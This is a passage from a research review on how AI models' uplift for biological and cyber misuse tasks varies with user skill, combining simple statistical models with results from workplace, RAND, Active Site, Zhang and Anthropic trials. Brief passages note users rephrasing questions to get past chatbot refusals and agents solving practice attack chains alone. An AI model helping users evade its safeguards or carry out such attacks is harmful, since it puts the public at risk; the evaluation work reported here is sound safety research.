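If m, the model's own success rate, is 30%, a user who would succeed 2% of the time gains 28 points, one at 20% gains 10, and one at 40% gains nothing. If a better model raises m to 60%, the same users gain 58, 40 and 20 points. Everyone below m rises to m, so the least skilled gain most on every scale. Substitution fits tasks that an agent can finish alone well, such as the cyber challenges that Claude Code solved for Sperisen and colleagues.

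The formula assumes that people know when the model is better than they are. Benzell and Myers admit that this assumption matters, because in some experiments people with AI did worse than people without it. A user at 40% who defers to a model at 30% loses 10 percentage points, while a user at 2% who defers to the same model gains 28. Misplaced trust therefore hurts skilled users more, as long as the model's answer works equally well whoever uses it.

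### A constant shift in the log-odds

Under substitution, the abilities of a user and an AI model never combine. A second account assumes that they do, and that access multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. Suppose access adds 2 to everyone's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

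| Unaided log-odds | Success without the model | Success with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10 points | 6.6 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 38 points | 4.2 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46 points | 2.7 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38 points | 1.8 |
| +2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10 points | 1.1 |

A shift of 2 in log-odds raises success rates most, by 46 percentage points, for users whose unaided log-odds are −1. The gain falls to 10 points at −4 and at +2. Users at −4 start so far from succeeding that most still fail after a large improvement in their odds (a floor effect), while users at +2 nearly always succeed already and have little room to improve (a ceiling effect). The gain peaks at −1 because the shift moves these users from below an even chance of success to above it, and success rates respond most to a change in log-odds near an even chance.

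Uplift peaks at a skill level of minus half the shift, so a stronger model moves the peak towards less skilled users. With a shift of 4, users at −2 gain most, and their success rate rises from 12% to 88%.

Making the task harder moves the peak in uplift toward more skilled users. Suppose a person's unaided log-odds of success are their skill minus the task's difficulty, and model access adds 2 to the log-odds of both a novice with skill 0 and an expert with skill 3.

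| Task | Novice's gain | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 1 | 46 points (from log-odds of −1) | 10 points (from +2) |
| Difficulty 4 | 10 points (from −4) | 46 points (from −1) |

The same model helps the novice most on the easier task and the expert most on the harder one, even if neither changes how they use it. Two trials could therefore produce different results about who benefits only because one set harder tasks. They could also differ only because they recruited from different skill ranges. A trial of people with skill levels between −1 and +2 would show uplift falling with skill, while a trial of people between −4 and −1 would show it rising.

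A trial that covers the whole range of skill can still miss the pattern if the researchers fit the regression at the start of this section, which assumes that uplift changes linearly with skill. With equal numbers of people at skill levels −4, −1 and +2, that regression gives d = 0 and an uplift of about 22 points for everyone, when the true uplifts are 10, 46 and 10 points. A logistic regression would also give d = 0, but correctly, because the shift in log-odds is the same at every skill level.

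The running example resembles this model. Its odds ratios of 3.13 and 2.25 correspond to log-odds shifts of 1.1 and 0.8, so access improves the two groups' odds by fairly similar amounts. Most of the difference between the 4-point and 20-point gains comes from the groups' different starting rates.

### A chain of steps

Many harmful projects consist of several steps that all have to work. Suppose a project has five independent steps. A novice completes each step with probability 0.4 alone and 0.6 with the model, and an expert completes each with probability 0.8 alone and 0.9 with the model.

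| | Each step | Whole project without the model | Whole project with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4⁵ = 1% | 0.6⁵ = 8% | 7 points |
| Expert | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8⁵ = 33% | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 26 points |

The novice gains twice as much as the expert at each step but only about a quarter as much overall. Help with one step is useful only if the other four succeed. For the unaided novice, the other four all succeed 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time, compared with 41% for the expert. Testing each step separately could therefore suggest that a model mainly helps novices, while testing the whole project would suggest that it mainly helps experts.

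The novice still gains more when uplift is measured as a ratio, since the novice's overall chance of success rises 7.6-fold and the expert's 1.8-fold. At least with these numbers, the ratio is larger for novices in all three models, so a trial with that result gives little evidence about which model is right. The absolute difference in the chance of success is more informative. Measured that way, uplift falls with skill in the substitution model, peaks at intermediate skill in the constant-shift model, and rises with skill over much of the range in the chain model.

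The task may also have a sixth step that the model can't help with, such as obtaining equipment or doing delicate work by hand. If the novice succeeds at this step 10% of the time and the expert 80%, the model raises the novice's overall chance of success from 0.1% to 0.8% and the expert's from 26% to 47%. The novice's gain shrinks from 7 percentage points to 0.7, and better help with the first five steps could not raise this novice's chance above 10%. The model still multiplies the novice's chance by 7.6 and the expert's by 1.8, because the sixth step reduces each person's chances with and without the model by the same proportion.

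This is a good reason to report ratios as well. If a trial leaves out a step that AI doesn't affect, the difference it measures will be too large for the full project, but the ratio will be right. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that differences suit public health, but argues that effects should multiply when one stage of the process being studied acts on the results of another.

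The steps of a real project are seldom independent. If half of novices have a 0.2 chance of passing each step and half have a 0.6 chance, the average is 0.4 per step. The group's success rate over five steps is then 3.9% rather than the 1% that the average implies, and nearly all of the successes come from the better half. In such a case, multiplying average pass rates from separate tests would understate how often novices finish a project.

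Handing work between a person and an AI model also takes effort. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several adjacent steps without a person in between. In their model, the gain depends on how many steps AI can do and whether those steps are adjacent. Giving AI a step that a person does better can be worthwhile if it keeps the sequence unbroken. The paper also finds that AI is more likely to do a step at work if it does the neighbouring ones. An unbroken run of AI steps also gives a novice fewer chances to misread an intermediate result.

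Substitution and a chain can also operate together. Benzell and Myers study a job with two tasks, of which AI can do only the first. Output is the square root of the product of the worker's skill at each task. For example, a novice with skills of 1 and 4 would produce 2, and an expert with skills of 9 and 36 would produce 18.

| AI's capability at the first task | Novice's output | Expert's output | Gap |
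|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| 9 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 16 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 25 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

At first only the novice uses the AI, which narrows the gap with the expert. Once the AI is better than the expert at the first task, both use it, and each further improvement helps the expert more, because the expert is better at the second task. In an experiment with an AI of capability 9, only novices would benefit. With a later version at 25, novices would gain 8 and experts 12. So results from one generation of models can be a poor guide to who will benefit from the next.

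This pattern depends on people who are better at one task also being better at the other. If strong performers owe their lead to one task and are weak at the other, an AI that does the other task helps them first and widens the gap immediately. Benzell and Myers report from earlier studies that mathematical and verbal skills correlate at about 0.7, but cognitive and manual skills correlate at between −0.4 and 0.1. Laboratory work needs both knowledge and careful hands, so a quiz on biological knowledge might be a poor measure of how well someone can do the part of the work that a chatbot can't.

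### Trials of ordinary work

Experiments on office work and small businesses are much larger than misuse trials and include examples of both substitution and complementarity (where AI helps skilled people more). Benzell and Myers list ten studies that compared stronger and weaker workers. AI narrowed the gap in seven, including studies of legal work, coding and professional writing, and widened it in the other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

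The best-known example of AI narrowing a skill gap is from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The technology is old; the company first piloted it in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. On average, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in this measure and small declines in quality. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, or about half an issue per hour, so they gained most in both percentage and absolute terms.

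This looks like substitution, because developers had trained the assistant on the conversations of successful agents, so it gave beginners something that the best agents already had. The study also found the largest gains on moderately rare problems. Agents had little experience of these, but the assistant had seen enough examples to help. Agents needed less help with common problems, and the assistant was less able to help with very rare ones.

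Managers decided who got the assistant first, so the main results don't come from a randomised trial. Sorting agents by recent performance also creates a risk of regression to the mean. Some agents in the bottom fifth may just have had a bad month and would have improved anyway, although the researchers checked for this and found little sign of it. A randomised follow-up at the Chinese retailer Alibaba deals with both problems. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,940 agents, about half of whom had access to an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. It divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment. Regression to the mean would affect agents both with and without the assistant, so it can't explain a difference between the two groups.

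| Earlier ratings | Effect on customer rating (1 to 5) | Reduction in time to identify the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | 6.6% |
| Second | +0.19 | 11.0% |
| Middle | +0.08 | 11.5% |
| Fourth | No significant effect | 7.4% |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | 4.0% |

For the same agents using the same tool, the effect on ratings falls steadily with skill and becomes negative for the most skilled, while the effect on speed is largest for those of middling skill. A ceiling on ratings could explain why the best agents' ratings didn't rise, but not why they fell. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how top agents handled several chats at once, since those who used it spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly later in the chat. They consider this evidence only suggestive.

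At Alibaba, the least skilled fifth used the assistant at a rate of 39% and the most skilled fifth at 18%. If skilled people ignore a tool, a trial of access will find little uplift for them even if the tool could help. The researchers also estimated the effect of actual use, and its effect on ratings varied more with skill than the effect of access did. Each one-unit rise in the usage rate added 2.1 points to the ratings of the least skilled fifth and took 1.5 points off those of the most skilled.

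Employees of one company have all passed the same hiring process, so they may differ much less than possible attackers do. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited a broader group, 1,174 adults in Argentina, between September and November 2025. Participants had to work out what was wrong at an imaginary business and write to their boss about it. The researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

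Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less. Access to AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap to 0.139. In the regression at the start of this section, b is 1.242, c is 0.548 and d is about −0.41. Scores with AI still varied widely, which suggests that the gap didn't narrow just because people reached the maximum score. The researchers designed the task to need no specialist knowledge, and education is not the same as skill in a particular domain. The trial shows that a chatbot can replace much of what general schooling adds to a written analysis, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that need years of specialist training.

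The clearest case of complementarity comes from Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly gave small-business owners access to an adviser that ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. They found no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If both estimates are right, the effect reverses direction between the two groups, and measuring performance on a different scale would not remove that reversal.

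The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) blame the losses on generic or misleading advice that weaker owners lacked the judgement to reject. None of the three models above can represent this, because in each of them access never lowers a novice's chances. A model would need a separate term for the damage that bad advice does to people who can't recognise the advice as bad.

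*Verified, not generated* (2026) suggests that AI narrowed gaps in studies where it carried expertise that weaker users lacked or where its output was reliably good, and widened gaps or did harm where users had to decide for themselves what to accept. An experiment with 758 management consultants fits this explanation. Cruces and colleagues report that, on tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants in the lower half improved by about 43% and those in the upper half by 17%. On a task beyond its abilities, according to *Verified, not generated*, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

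The explanation is plausible, but it was devised after the results were known, and studies of software developers don't fit it neatly. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which the less experienced gained more from AI, and a 2026 analysis of more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains went mainly to the experienced. The experiments assigned access to AI, while developers in the larger analysis chose whether to adopt it, so its result may partly reflect who chose to use AI and for what.

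With AI, people with different skills can perform similarly at one step of a task but not at the next. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment designed in 2024 with 78 employees of the trading company IG Group. Web analysts, whose job includes writing investment articles, did this task with AI, as did marketing staff and technology specialists. At the planning stage, the three groups earned similar grades, between 4.05 and 4.18 out of 5. At the writing stage, the analysts averaged 3.96 and the marketing staff 3.92, but the technology specialists averaged only 3.42. These grades do not measure how much each group gained from AI.

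Skill at using LLMs may affect uplift more than domain skill does. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with an LLM or with traditional materials. The ability to get useful output from the model, filter it and check it predicted who gained most from the LLM, while prior knowledge and university grades did not. If this holds for harmful tasks, AI literacy would predict uplift better than scientific training does.

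### Experts and novices working with an agent

Most of these studies tested assistants that suggest text. Agents do the work themselves, which changes what the user has to contribute. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Everyone worked with the agent, so the study can't estimate uplift, and the researchers present its findings as hypotheses for larger studies. It does show how people of different skill levels used the same tool.

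Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so they had to create a substitute for that information. Without human guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions, so the model's high accuracy didn't show whether it could predict who would leave.

The eight participants with more data-science expertise tended to break the problem into parts, question assumptions and steer the agent. The twelve novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted the agent's output. The novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete but scored lower for validity, at 50% against the experts' 59%. Experts understood their own results better, scoring 51% on average against the novices' 22%. With so few people, the differences in completeness and validity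 could easily be due to chance.

Expertise gave only limited protection against the hidden circular error. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 made the error and none of them noticed it. Four of the 11 were experts. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, and the experts who understood little had mostly left the work to the agent. Skill seems to help only when people use it, and a capable agent makes it easy to hand over the work instead.

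Grading this task on completeness would probably favour novices, while grading it on validity would probably favour experts. Validity is usually the better measure for misuse, because a plan that looks finished but doesn't work harms nobody. The time limit may also matter, since an attacker may have months. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that LLMs can narrow differences in skill when time is short and favour experts when it is unlimited.

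## What biological and cyber trials have found by skill level

To compare uplift by skill level, a trial needs four groups: skilled people with and without access to a model, and unskilled people with and without it. Few misuse trials have all four. Most recruit only novices, Anthropic's 2026 biology trials recruited only people with doctoral-level training, and one study compares novices who have AI with experts who don't.

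*Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan et al., 2024) describes an early OpenAI trial with 50 biology experts who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, some people had only the internet and others also had GPT-4. They wrote answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of 10.

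GPT-4 raised trained biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25. It raised their completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant. The model dates from 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest, but the later biology trials don't repeat the comparison between trained biologists and students.

### Novices and technical participants at RAND

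The best recent comparison is a cyber trial of attackers below expert level, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned from RAND. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest had no AI. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of questions that together made up a complete attack on a practice system.

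The trial compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Neither group consisted of expert attackers, so the comparison covers only the lower part of the skill range. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, a difference of 13 points. Hardly anyone in either group finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and RAND calls the result "limited evidence" of higher uplift among novices.

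If there were equal numbers of novices and technical participants, each group would have had about 39 people per arm. The gains would then be about seven extra successes among novices and two among technical participants.

The easiest chain is also where technical participants were most likely to hit a ceiling. If novices went from 30% to 48% and technical participants from 93% to 98%, access would have multiplied the novices' odds of success by 2.2 and the technical participants' odds by 3.7. The gains of 18 and 5 points could therefore have come from a model that improved the technical participants' odds more. Harder tasks would remove the ceiling, but RAND's harder chains were so hard that both groups scored at or near zero.

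Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, and access to AI can change who fails. If AI helps some slow novices finish who would otherwise have run out of time, their long times raise the AI group's average, and the 2.2 figure would understate the speed-up for novices who would have finished anyway.

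Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than a boost at every step. This help adds little to the chance of finishing. Suppose a novice has a 0.4 chance of passing each of five independent steps, and AI raises the chance at the first step to 0.8. The chance of finishing doubles, but only from about 1% to 2%. A trial that records only finished chains would almost certainly miss this effect, although it might matter a lot for an attacker who can keep trying for months.

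In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those (a fifth of everyone with access) needed three or more follow-ups. RAND's figures therefore describe chatbots with their safeguards on, whereas the models in the Active Site laboratory trial had no safety classifiers running. This difference makes the two trials hard to compare. It could also affect the pattern by skill, since a technical user may know how to rephrase a question to look like ordinary security work. Safeguards were a smaller obstacle in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication that they had difficulty getting around them.

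### After agents solved the same challenges

RAND's later test of agents changes what these results mean for today's attackers. The human participants had up to eight hours and used chatbots from August 2025 or earlier. When Sperisen and colleagues retested the challenges using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each one in under an hour. The runs cost less than $20 in total, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

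If an agent succeeds regardless of who uses it, each group's uplift is 100% minus its unaided success rate. On the harder chains, where both groups' unaided rates were close to zero, novices and technical participants would both gain nearly 100 points, so the interaction between skill and AI access would be close to zero. On the easiest chain, novices would gain more, by the amount that technical participants outperform them without AI. The 13-point gap between the groups in the 2025 trial would then not predict the gap with agents, because it depended on what people could do with a chatbot's suggestions.

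The retest had no human participants, so this is a prediction rather than a measurement. Some novices might fail to install the agent, or stop it too early. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that non-technical users may find installation daunting, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help. In at least one run, they also saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

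Skill may still matter against a defended target. The practice systems were passive, with nobody watching for intruders. If an attack also requires noticing a defender's response and changing plans, and agents do this badly, that step still depends on the user. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, which would show whether this is so.

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest doesn't fill the gap, because the company sorted teams by their results in the contest itself. News outlets drew opposite conclusions from those results. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. Hack The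 Box says the AI teams' advantage peaked at 3.89 times on medium-difficulty challenges, "exactly where mid-career analysts operate", and advises companies to give AI to those analysts first. But all the teams faced the same challenges, so this figure shows which tasks AI teams were relatively good at, not which people gain most from AI.

### Differences among beginners in the laboratory

The Active Site trial (Hong and colleagues) recruited only novices, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience, but it can still show whether uplift varied among them. Of its 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience.

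In the LLM arm, 5.2% of participants completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the control arm. The 95% confidence interval for uplift ran from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. Only nine people succeeded, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for factors that changed the uplift only in the cell-growing task, where more than half of the participants succeeded.

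| Trait | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Prior LLM experience | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |

The ratio measures how the effect of access changes when a trait rises by one standard deviation. If the ratio is 1, access multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor. The ratio for biology experience is 0.68, so this factor is about a third smaller for someone one standard deviation more experienced.

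Combining the paper's estimates with the two arms' success rates gives approximate figures for novices with different amounts of experience. For someone with no experience (a score of about 0 on the experience survey, one standard deviation below the average), the success rate would rise from 51% without LLMs to 73% with them, a gain of 22 points. For someone with a little experience (a score of about 9, one standard deviation above), it would rise from 60% to 64%, a gain of 4 points.

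This resembles RAND's 18 and 5, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.34 to 1.36, so with each standard deviation of experience, the uplift factor could fall by two-thirds, stay the same, or rise by a third. Hong and colleagues accurately report that they identified no subgroup with a substantially different effect, but this does not show that uplift was the same for everyone.

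Reasoning ability predicted success by about the same amount in both arms. Each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 in the control arm and 1.84 in the LLM arm. If LLM use had substituted for participants' own reasoning, better reasoners should have lost some of their advantage. The result fits a constant shift in the log-odds better than substitution, but the interval is too wide to rule substitution out.

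Participants with more prior LLM experience seem to have gained less from the model, although chance could explain this too. If AI literacy is what lets people benefit from a model, these participants should have gained more, as Anand found in the experiment on studying a technical subject. Everyone had four hours of LLM training before the trial, which may have helped the inexperienced catch up. Self-reported experience is also only a rough guide to AI literacy.

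As at RAND, LLMs most clearly helped people make partial progress on tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the LLM arm than of the control arm reached the step. The LLM arm also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. People with LLMs started more tasks and got further, but this rarely led to more completed tasks within eight weeks.

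*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that also covered only novices. The pilot randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five, one with ChatGPT o1 and a control group with only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the ChatGPT group and one in the control group completed a three-day procedure. After a second attempt, the paper gives totals of four for the ChatGPT group and three for the control group, although its account of the control group adds up to two. A specialist advised people who got stuck, so the second-attempt results partly reflect human help.

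### How much of the failure was bad advice

One explanation for the Active Site result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and which text conveys badly. On this view, novices would fail however good the advice was. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND tested this explanation by examining the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026).

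The analysis concentrates on a two-stage task. Participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then carry out the work by hand. According to the original coding, 60 people in the LLM arm requested materials, 56 of them requested the correct ones, and 12 finished the task. Only 12 of 56 (21%) therefore appeared to have managed the hands-on stage.

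But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another 4 used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded by hand, and 12 of them (41%) did.

| Stage | People who reached it | People who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing materials and method | 60 | 29 (48%) |
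| Hands-on work | 29 | 12 (41%) |

Thirty-one people failed at the computer stage and 17 at the hands-on stage. Many of the failures therefore came at the stage where a language model should have been most useful, and the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice there.

Better advice could have changed the result of this task considerably. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded by hand, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The success rate would have been 32% in the LLM arm and 18% in the control arm, so uplift would have been about +14 points instead of −3. This is close to a best case. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would also have failed by hand. If they were less careful in general, fewer than 41% of them would have succeeded at that stage.

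Wrong advice probably affects some users more than others. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and that they handle low-quality prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. If people who know little biology write worse prompts, the newer models should help them most. But this is an inference from how the models respond, not a measured difference between users.

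### Novices with AI and experts without it

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% among novices, whom they defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The headline figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since the paper reports an odds-ratio confidence interval for it (2.63 to 6.87) and 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%.

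The study can't show how uplift varied with background among its novices, because the two groups did different tasks. The ten people from mainly non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, while the 47 with technical training did coding tasks and longer problems.

Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts on four of the tests. Novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of them but lost on the fourth, a molecular biology test, where they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%. The experts had no access to LLMs, so the study did not measure how much LLMs help experts.

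| Test | Novices without LLMs | Novices with LLMs | Experts without LLMs | Experts with LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | Not measured |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | Not measured |

The interaction cannot be calculated without the last column, but the other three columns show how high experts would have had to score with LLMs to gain more than novices. On the virology test, novices gained 22.6 points and experts scored 22.2% without LLMs, so experts would have needed more than 44.8% with them. On the pathogen test, they would have needed more than 61.9%.

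LLMs working alone averaged 41.1% on the pathogen test, so an expert who simply passed on a typical model's answers would have gained about 10 points, a third of the novices' gain. To match the novices' 31-point gain, experts with LLMs would have had to beat the models' average by about 20 points. That could happen if experts are good at catching the models' errors and the models fill gaps in the experts' knowledge, but the study provides no evidence either way.

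Experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on most of these tests, so part of the novices' lead may come from having more time. Even a fair comparison would show only that AI can bring a novice up to an expert's unaided level, not that novices gain more from AI than experts do, because experts can use AI too.

### Trained biologists with AI

Anthropic's trials cover the other end of the skill range. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a trial in which PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a detailed protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists have already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have made the procedure fail.

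In one trial, the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, which were significantly better than those of the six biologists who had only the internet. None of the protocols was complete. The trial suggests that people with years of training can still gain from a model, at least in writing protocols, but it included no novices for comparison.

The averages are unstable because the groups are so small. Ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while ten using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. The older model could seem better because of chance or because of the trial conditions, since the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

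Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent without a biologist. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used the model. If the biologists' training added little to what the model could write alone, a novice who handed the job to the agent might have produced a similar protocol, and would have gained more because they started from a lower level. This is the substitution pattern, but it applies only to the document. Anthropic stresses that a large gap remains between writing a protocol and carrying it out.

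A second trial asked biologists with the same kind of training to use the model to construct scenarios for a biological catastrophe. None of them produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, and Anthropic concludes that the model is a powerful "force-multiplier of existing capabilities". That would mean skilled people gain more from the model, which the comparison doesn't establish, because Anthropic also says that credible routes to such harm are already accessible to experts. The experts' plans may have been better because of what they already knew. In the regression with access and skill, this would be a large c (the skilled users' lead without AI) and not necessarily a positive d (the interaction).

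More than a dozen specialists also tested the model in a red-teaming exercise and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Several of the specialists independently concluded that the model "helps most where the user knows least". One of them cautioned that this impression may arise partly because errors are harder to recognise outside one's own field.

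Specialists may miss more of a model's errors outside their own field, which could seriously distort their comparisons. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are wrong in every field, and that a virologist notices 80% of the errors in virology but only 20% of those in engineering. To the virologist, the model will seem wrong 24% of the time in virology and 6% of the time in engineering, although it is equally reliable in both. The specialists also compared topics rather than people with different levels of skill. A virologist who knows no engineering can still read a technical paper and plan an experiment, whereas a beginner may be unable to do either.

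People's impressions of how much a model helps can also be wrong in other ways. In the Active Site trial, the LLM arm's belief that LLMs were helping fell between week 2 and week 8, while the control arm's belief that LLMs would have helped rose, so at least one group was misjudging the effect.

Anthropic's figures are also specific to a model it has since surpassed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the two as configurations of the company's most capable model.

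### Which way the interaction points

Only three of these trials support an estimate of how uplift differs between people with more and less skill.

| Trial | Gain of the less skilled | Gain of the more skilled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (accuracy of written answers, out of 10) | 0.25 (students) | 0.88 (experts) |
| Aguirre and colleagues (easiest attack chain) | 18 points (novices) | 5 points (technical participants) |
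| Hong and colleagues (growing cells) | About 22 points (no experience) | About 4 points (a little experience) |

The two later trials suggest that the less skilled gain more, and the OpenAI trial suggests the opposite. Chance could explain all three patterns.

The three results could all be correct, because they cover different parts of the skill range. The two later trials compare beginners with slightly more advanced people, on tasks that many participants can finish. The OpenAI trial compares students with people with doctorates, on harder questions and with a much weaker model. If access to a model adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds of success, success rates rise more for less skilled people when tasks are easy and models are strong, and more for skilled people when tasks are hard and models are weak. The results fit this account, but three trials that differ in subject, model,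 task and definition of skill can't test it.

The remaining evidence suggests that less skilled users gain more on work that a model can do by itself. RAND's agents solved the challenges without expert prompting, and Anthropic's agent wrote protocols about as good as those of biologists who used the same model. The user's skill seems to have added little in either case, so people with the lowest unaided success rates have the most to gain. There is much less evidence about work that people must do by hand. The Active Site trial included no experienced biologists, and its participants used models that often gave them wrong advice. It is still unknown how much a current model would help a trained biologist at the bench, compared with a beginner.

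## Why small trials say little about subgroups

Chance could explain all three measured differences in uplift between more and less skilled people, although two of the trials had more than 150 participants. A trial of that size can detect a large average effect, but detecting a difference between two groups' effects usually takes several times as many people.

### Why the standard error doubles

The standard error of an estimate is roughly how far chance typically moves it from the truth. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If individual results have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n results has a standard error of σ/√n. The difference between two averages is less certain than either one, because the squares of their standard errors add.

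Suppose a trial has N participants, half with access to a model and half without. Half the participants in each arm are skilled, and the standard deviation σ is the same in every group.

1. The average effect compares two arms of N/2 people, so its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.
2. The effect in one skill group compares two cells of N/4 people, so its standard error is √(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = 2.83σ/√N.
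3. The interaction is one group's effect minus the other's. It involves all four cells, so its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need four times as many people to measure the interaction as precisely as the average.

For a task scored as success or failure, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It is highest, at 0.5, when half the participants succeed. The uplift studies covered in the 2025 interviews had a median of 110 participants. At a 50% success rate, a trial of that size has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points for the average effect and 19 points for the interaction.

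Uneven groups make the interaction harder to estimate. If a fraction q of the N participants is skilled, the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√(Nq(1 − q)), which is smallest when q is 0.5. A trial in which only 10% of participants are skilled needs 2.8 times as many people as an evenly split one to reach the same standard error.

### Four times or sixteen times

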